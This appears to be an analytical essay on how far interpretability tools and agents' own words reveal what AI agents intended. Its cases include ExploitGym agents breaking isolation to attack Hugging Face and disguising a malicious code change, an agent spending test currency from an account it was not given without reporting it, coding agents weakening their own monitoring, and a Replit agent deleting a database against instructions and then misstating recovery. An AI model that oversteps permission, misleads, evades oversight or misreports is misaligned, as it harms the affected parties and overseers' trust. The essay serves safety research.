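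Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with real use, made the test prompts more realistic, and steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested. The NLA's measure of test awareness generally moved in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows only that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use. A state that represented artificial wording would respond in much the same way, so the results don't show that the model believed it was in a test.

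They propose a way to test claims about purpose. Researchers would edit only the part of a description that says what a state is for, pass both versions through the reconstructor, and steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support that part of the description. If it does, the researchers can check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. For the disk agent, they could change "wants the backups gone" to "wants to keep the backups". A drop in deletions would show that the edited state affects the decision, though the vector might again be acting as an instruction to keep the backups.

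Another option is to train the model to be easier to read. Dingeto trained a small model, Pythia-160M, to keep chosen information in a form that simple probes can recover. An independent probe then flagged false claims about that information, even after an adversary had edited the descriptions to get good reconstruction scores. A developer might use this to track whether an agent represents a file as the only copy, but the method works only for information chosen in advance.

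### Wanted, accepted or ignored

If a probe, a question-answering decoder and an NLA all indicated that the network represented the loss of the backups while the agent was considering the command, together they would be good evidence that the agent foresaw the loss. None of them can directly show whether the agent wanted the loss, accepted it as an unwanted side effect, or ignored it.

An intervention might come closer. Researchers could suppress the state that represents the loss, run many copies of the agent from just before the deletion, and count how often the copies delete the folder.

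| If the agent | Deletions after suppressing the state |
|---|---|
| Wanted the loss | Fall |
| Accepted the loss as a cost | Rise, or stay the same if the agent nearly always deletes the folder anyway |
| Ignored the loss | Stay the same |

Suppressing these activations resembles telling the agent that a second backup exists, but it adds no message that the agent could take as a hint. It would be difficult to do without side effects, because the network may use the same activations to represent that the files are backups at all. Suppressing them could then make the agent misunderstand what the folder contains.

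Even a clean result might not show whether the agent accepted the loss or ignored it. Researchers could reduce the need for disk space until the agent deletes the folder about half the time, then suppress the state again. If deletions rise, expecting the loss had made the agent less likely to delete the folder in that version of the job. But the agent might not have weighed the loss in the original version, where space was short.

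A fall in deletions wouldn't prove that the agent wanted the loss either. Deleting old backups is a common chore, so a representation of backups might make a delete command more likely through habit. Something similar may have happened in the maze experiment. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, GPT-OSS-20B still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned from games to associate keys with goals.

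The key clearly influenced where the model went. That might be enough to show that the model intended to get the key under Bentham's criterion, since the prospect of getting it may have helped cause the moves. It would not be enough under Duff's test, because a run that reached the goal without the key would still have succeeded. An expected loss could likewise make an agent more likely to delete something without being what the agent was trying to achieve, and current methods can't detect that difference from its activations.

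## What did agents' own words settle in real incidents?

When an agent causes trouble outside an experiment, investigators usually start with what it wrote. They may have its reasoning before it acted, its report after it finished, and its answers to later questions. The public record of each of the three incidents below lacks at least one of these.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, and many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging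 Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined why the agents did it. They investigated for METR, which evaluates AI systems, with help from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

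Some agents wrote that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

These lines are good evidence that the agents knew they had no permission, because what an agent mentions is stronger evidence than what it leaves out. Wijk and colleagues had a language model search samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for such remarks. They report that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended, and found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. This suggests that the knowledge was common, but doesn't prove that all 700 agents had it.

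In rare cases, the knowledge also affected what an agent did. One agent refused to take part. Another had a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Because of the "huge ethical risks" (in the investigators' paraphrase), it did neither, but it kept using stolen credentials. These cases show that at least some agents were doing more than repeating a familiar warning.

The agents clearly intended to get into Hugging Face's systems, because they worked towards it for many hours and divided up the job. But by Duff's test, breaking the rules was not their aim, though they knew they lacked permission and accepted that. Before the main attack, some agents had asked for access to private datasets in the ordinary way, and a few had received it. An agent that would have been just as happy with permission has not failed by its own standards if it turns out to have permission.

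There is less evidence from the end of the job, because a large share of the agents stopped suddenly early on 12 July, probably before they could submit anything, and Wijk and colleagues did not look closely at what the others submitted. But the agents did describe their work to outsiders while they worked. One labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code "isolated diagnostics". The agent knew what the change was for, so the label is fairly strong evidence that it intended to mislead.

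It is less clear whom the agent meant to mislead. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people.

Nobody could question most of the agents after the incident, because about 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted. Their explanations might have been worth little anyway, but the investigators could also no longer rerun the model under different conditions.

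### Did the agents want the answers or the scorer?

Wijk and colleagues judge that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

Part of the case for this is what the agents believed. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method, so they still needed a way to get it accepted.

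The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had. The attack makes sense only given what they believed, as with Duff's swindler, who thought he had to lie to get the money.

The rest of the case comes from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every motive each agent expressed.

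| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two motives overlap heavily. If 97 agents expressed one and 89 the other, at least 86 expressed both. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%.

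That choice is the weakest step. Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, partly because an agent might want records of earlier attempts to learn about the scorer. They also say they had no time to check the labels in detail and there may be errors. So 60% is a rough estimate of what the agents wrote about most, and Kimi's notes to the investors showed that the reasons a model cites most often may not be the ones that influence it most.

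The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol as their reader, and other copies of that model had made up about 5% of the agents involved. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its summary of the "isolated diagnostics" episode failed to make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. A second copy, asked to review the episode, wrote that the first may have made it sound too worrying. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of deliberate lying but say they can't rule it out.

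OpenAI interpreted the motive differently in its statement on the incident, saying the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and broke in to get test solutions. The traces offer some support for that interpretation too, since 89 of the 100 agents expressed an interest in solutions or earlier attempts.

The agents' behaviour after the attack failed to get them what they wanted could help decide between the two, since an agent should lose interest once it learns that it can't reach its goal. One agent, which had organised much of the earlier research into cheating, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test's target programs. It sent other agents to look for a link and seemed to lose interest when they found none. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of time. The wider attack also faded after turning up little about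 the scorer, but many of the agents had stopped running by then.

A counterfactual test would have been better evidence. Researchers could have given some agents the scorer's code and others the solutions, then checked which group still attacked.

Some agents may have had no definite aim beyond gaining access. Wijk and colleagues say that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. The first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers wanted the logs of earlier agents that had attempted its task. It reasoned that even if they had all failed, their logs "could have novel exploration".

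None of these reasons explains why the agents were so ready to break into systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that, according to OpenAI's technical report, training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. An agent could correctly say that it wanted to learn about the scorer without knowing about that training, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students gave reasons for saying "Tide" without mentioning the word pairs.

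### Spending somebody else's test currency

OpenAI disclosed a smaller incident in autumn 2026, and the reasoning is easier to follow because only one agent was involved. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, the agent ran on an internal research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family. Its training task required it to put programs on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. This required a small amount of test currency, which has no monetary value.

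The agent couldn't get any Sepolia currency from the usual free sources, so it looked for accounts that anyone could open with publicly known credentials, and found one with enough. Before spending the money, it wrote, "But using public known ky/funds ethically?" It then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and that Sepolia currency was worthless, so using it was fine. The payment went through, and the agent's final report didn't say where the funds had come from.

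The agent's reasoning shows that it meant to spend those funds as a means of finishing its task. It also knew that they came from an account it hadn't been given, because otherwise it would have had no reason to raise the question of ethics.

It is harder to tell whether the agent expected anyone to lose out. It was right that the currency had no monetary value, but it was guessing when it called the account "abandoned". The credentials were publicly known, so anyone could use the account, and a developer might still have been using it for tests. The agent may have believed its guess, or it may have already decided to spend the currency and then come up with a reason, as Esakkiraja and colleagues' steered models did.

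Researchers could rerun the job with signs that somebody had used the account that morning. If the agent left the money alone, its belief that the funds were abandoned probably mattered. If it spent the money anyway, the belief may have played no part in its decision, or the currency's lack of value may have been reason enough.

OpenAI concluded that the model had substituted its own judgment about likely harm for the account holder's permission. This is true whether or not the agent sincerely thought the funds were abandoned.

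The agent's final report is weaker evidence than its reasoning. Tom's Guide writes that the agent "chose not to inform its developers", which implies that it considered telling them and decided against it. The earlier reasoning shows that the agent noticed something questionable about the funds, but it decided that spending them was fine and may have thought the matter too minor to report. Models' final answers leave out much of what their reasoning contains, as Young found with hints. To show concealment, investigators would need the agent's reasoning from when it wrote the report, and the published account quotes none.

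There is also no published answer from the agent to a question about the funds. The incident took place on 26 June, and OpenAI didn't discover it until 25 September.

When an agent's reasoning raises an objection and then dismisses it, even the developer can be left unsure of the motive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that two agents weakened safety monitoring during ordinary coding jobs after asking themselves whether to keep it. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had no "satisfying explanation" for what they did.

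### The Replit database

In the best-known case of an agent explaining itself, almost all the public evidence comes from after the incident. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose service writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

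Lemkin asked the agent what had happened and posted its replies online. The agent said it had seen empty database results, panicked, and ignored his instructions. It also told him the data could not be recovered. He tried the recovery function anyway, and it worked.

The replies don't establish that the agent foresaw the loss, although many people read them as a confession. The detail about empty results, if true, suggests that the agent didn't foresee it, because an agent that thought the database was empty had less reason to expect its command to destroy anything.

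The agent's admission that it ignored instructions bears only on whether it knew it lacked permission, and it isn't strong evidence even of that. Lemkin's instructions were part of the conversation, so anyone who read it could see that the agent had broken them. The later admission doesn't show that the agent was considering those instructions when it ran the command.

"Panicked" is even harder to assess. It might correspond to something in the network, such as a strong tendency to act at once, or the agent might just be repeating what people usually say after doing something rash.

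The agent's false claim that the database couldn't be restored is the most useful part of the record, because Lemkin could check it. The agent may have been lying, but it's hard to see what it stood to gain, since the claim made the damage look worse. It may have answered from general knowledge, because many deleted databases can't be restored. Either way, it gave its reasons for the deletion in the same conversation as this false claim. Those reasons could still be right, but Lemkin had no similar way to check them.

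The agent's published words contain no sign that it wanted the records gone, but they don't settle whether it did or what it expected the command to do. Its reasoning from just before the command would have been better evidence than any of the apologies.

### How a bad outcome changes the reading

All three incidents harmed someone, and that affects how people read an agent's words. Knobe measured this effect by questioning 78 people in a New York park about a company chairman.

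Half of them read that the chairman's profitable programme would also harm the environment, and the other half read that it would help. In both versions, he says he doesn't care about the environmental effect, and the predicted effect occurs.

When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of respondents said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe got a similar result with a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill and doesn't care what happens to them. When the order put them in danger, 77% called that effect intentional, compared with 30% when it took them out of danger.

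A reader's verdict that an agent acted "intentionally" is weaker evidence of the agent's aim when the effect was harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that the agent acted in order to cause the effect, and that readers say "intentionally" 95% of the time when it did. Suppose also that, when the agent merely foresaw the effect and didn't care, readers say so as often as Knobe's participants did, which was 23% of the time for a helpful effect and 82% for a harmful one. The verdict then raises the probability that the effect was the agent's aim to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.23), or about 81%, if the effect was helpful, but only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.82), or about 54%, if it was harmful.

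Knobe's participants may not have been making a mistake. If Duff is right that "intentionally" assigns responsibility, people may reasonably blame the chairman for the harm without giving him credit for the help. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the word "intentionally" that he wanted to cause the harm.

Knobe told participants what the chairman knew and wanted, but an investigator reading an agent's transcript has to infer both, and disapproval could affect that inference too. Knobe's chairman was human, so the size of the effect may differ for AI agents.

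Readers can check their judgment of an agent's intentions by keeping its words the same and imagining a good side effect instead of a harmful one. Suppose the agents searching Hugging Face for clues about the scorer had known that their intrusion would also close a security hole, and had written only that this was outside their scope and that they should continue. Few people would say the agents had set out to make Hugging Face safer. If they show the same indifference to a harmful effect, that is no better evidence that they set out to do damage.

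Tom's Guide compares the agent in the test-currency case to a thief who tells himself that he has to steal to survive. The agent's reasoning supports part of that comparison, because it talked itself into using funds that weren't its own. The omission of the transaction from its final report adds much less support. If the transaction had instead added worthless currency to the account and the report hadn't mentioned it, most readers would assume that the agent hadn't thought the detail worth including.

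If the Replit agent's command had repaired the database, the agent would still have acted without permission, but hardly anyone would have taken "I panicked and ignored your instructions" to mean that it knew what the command would do.
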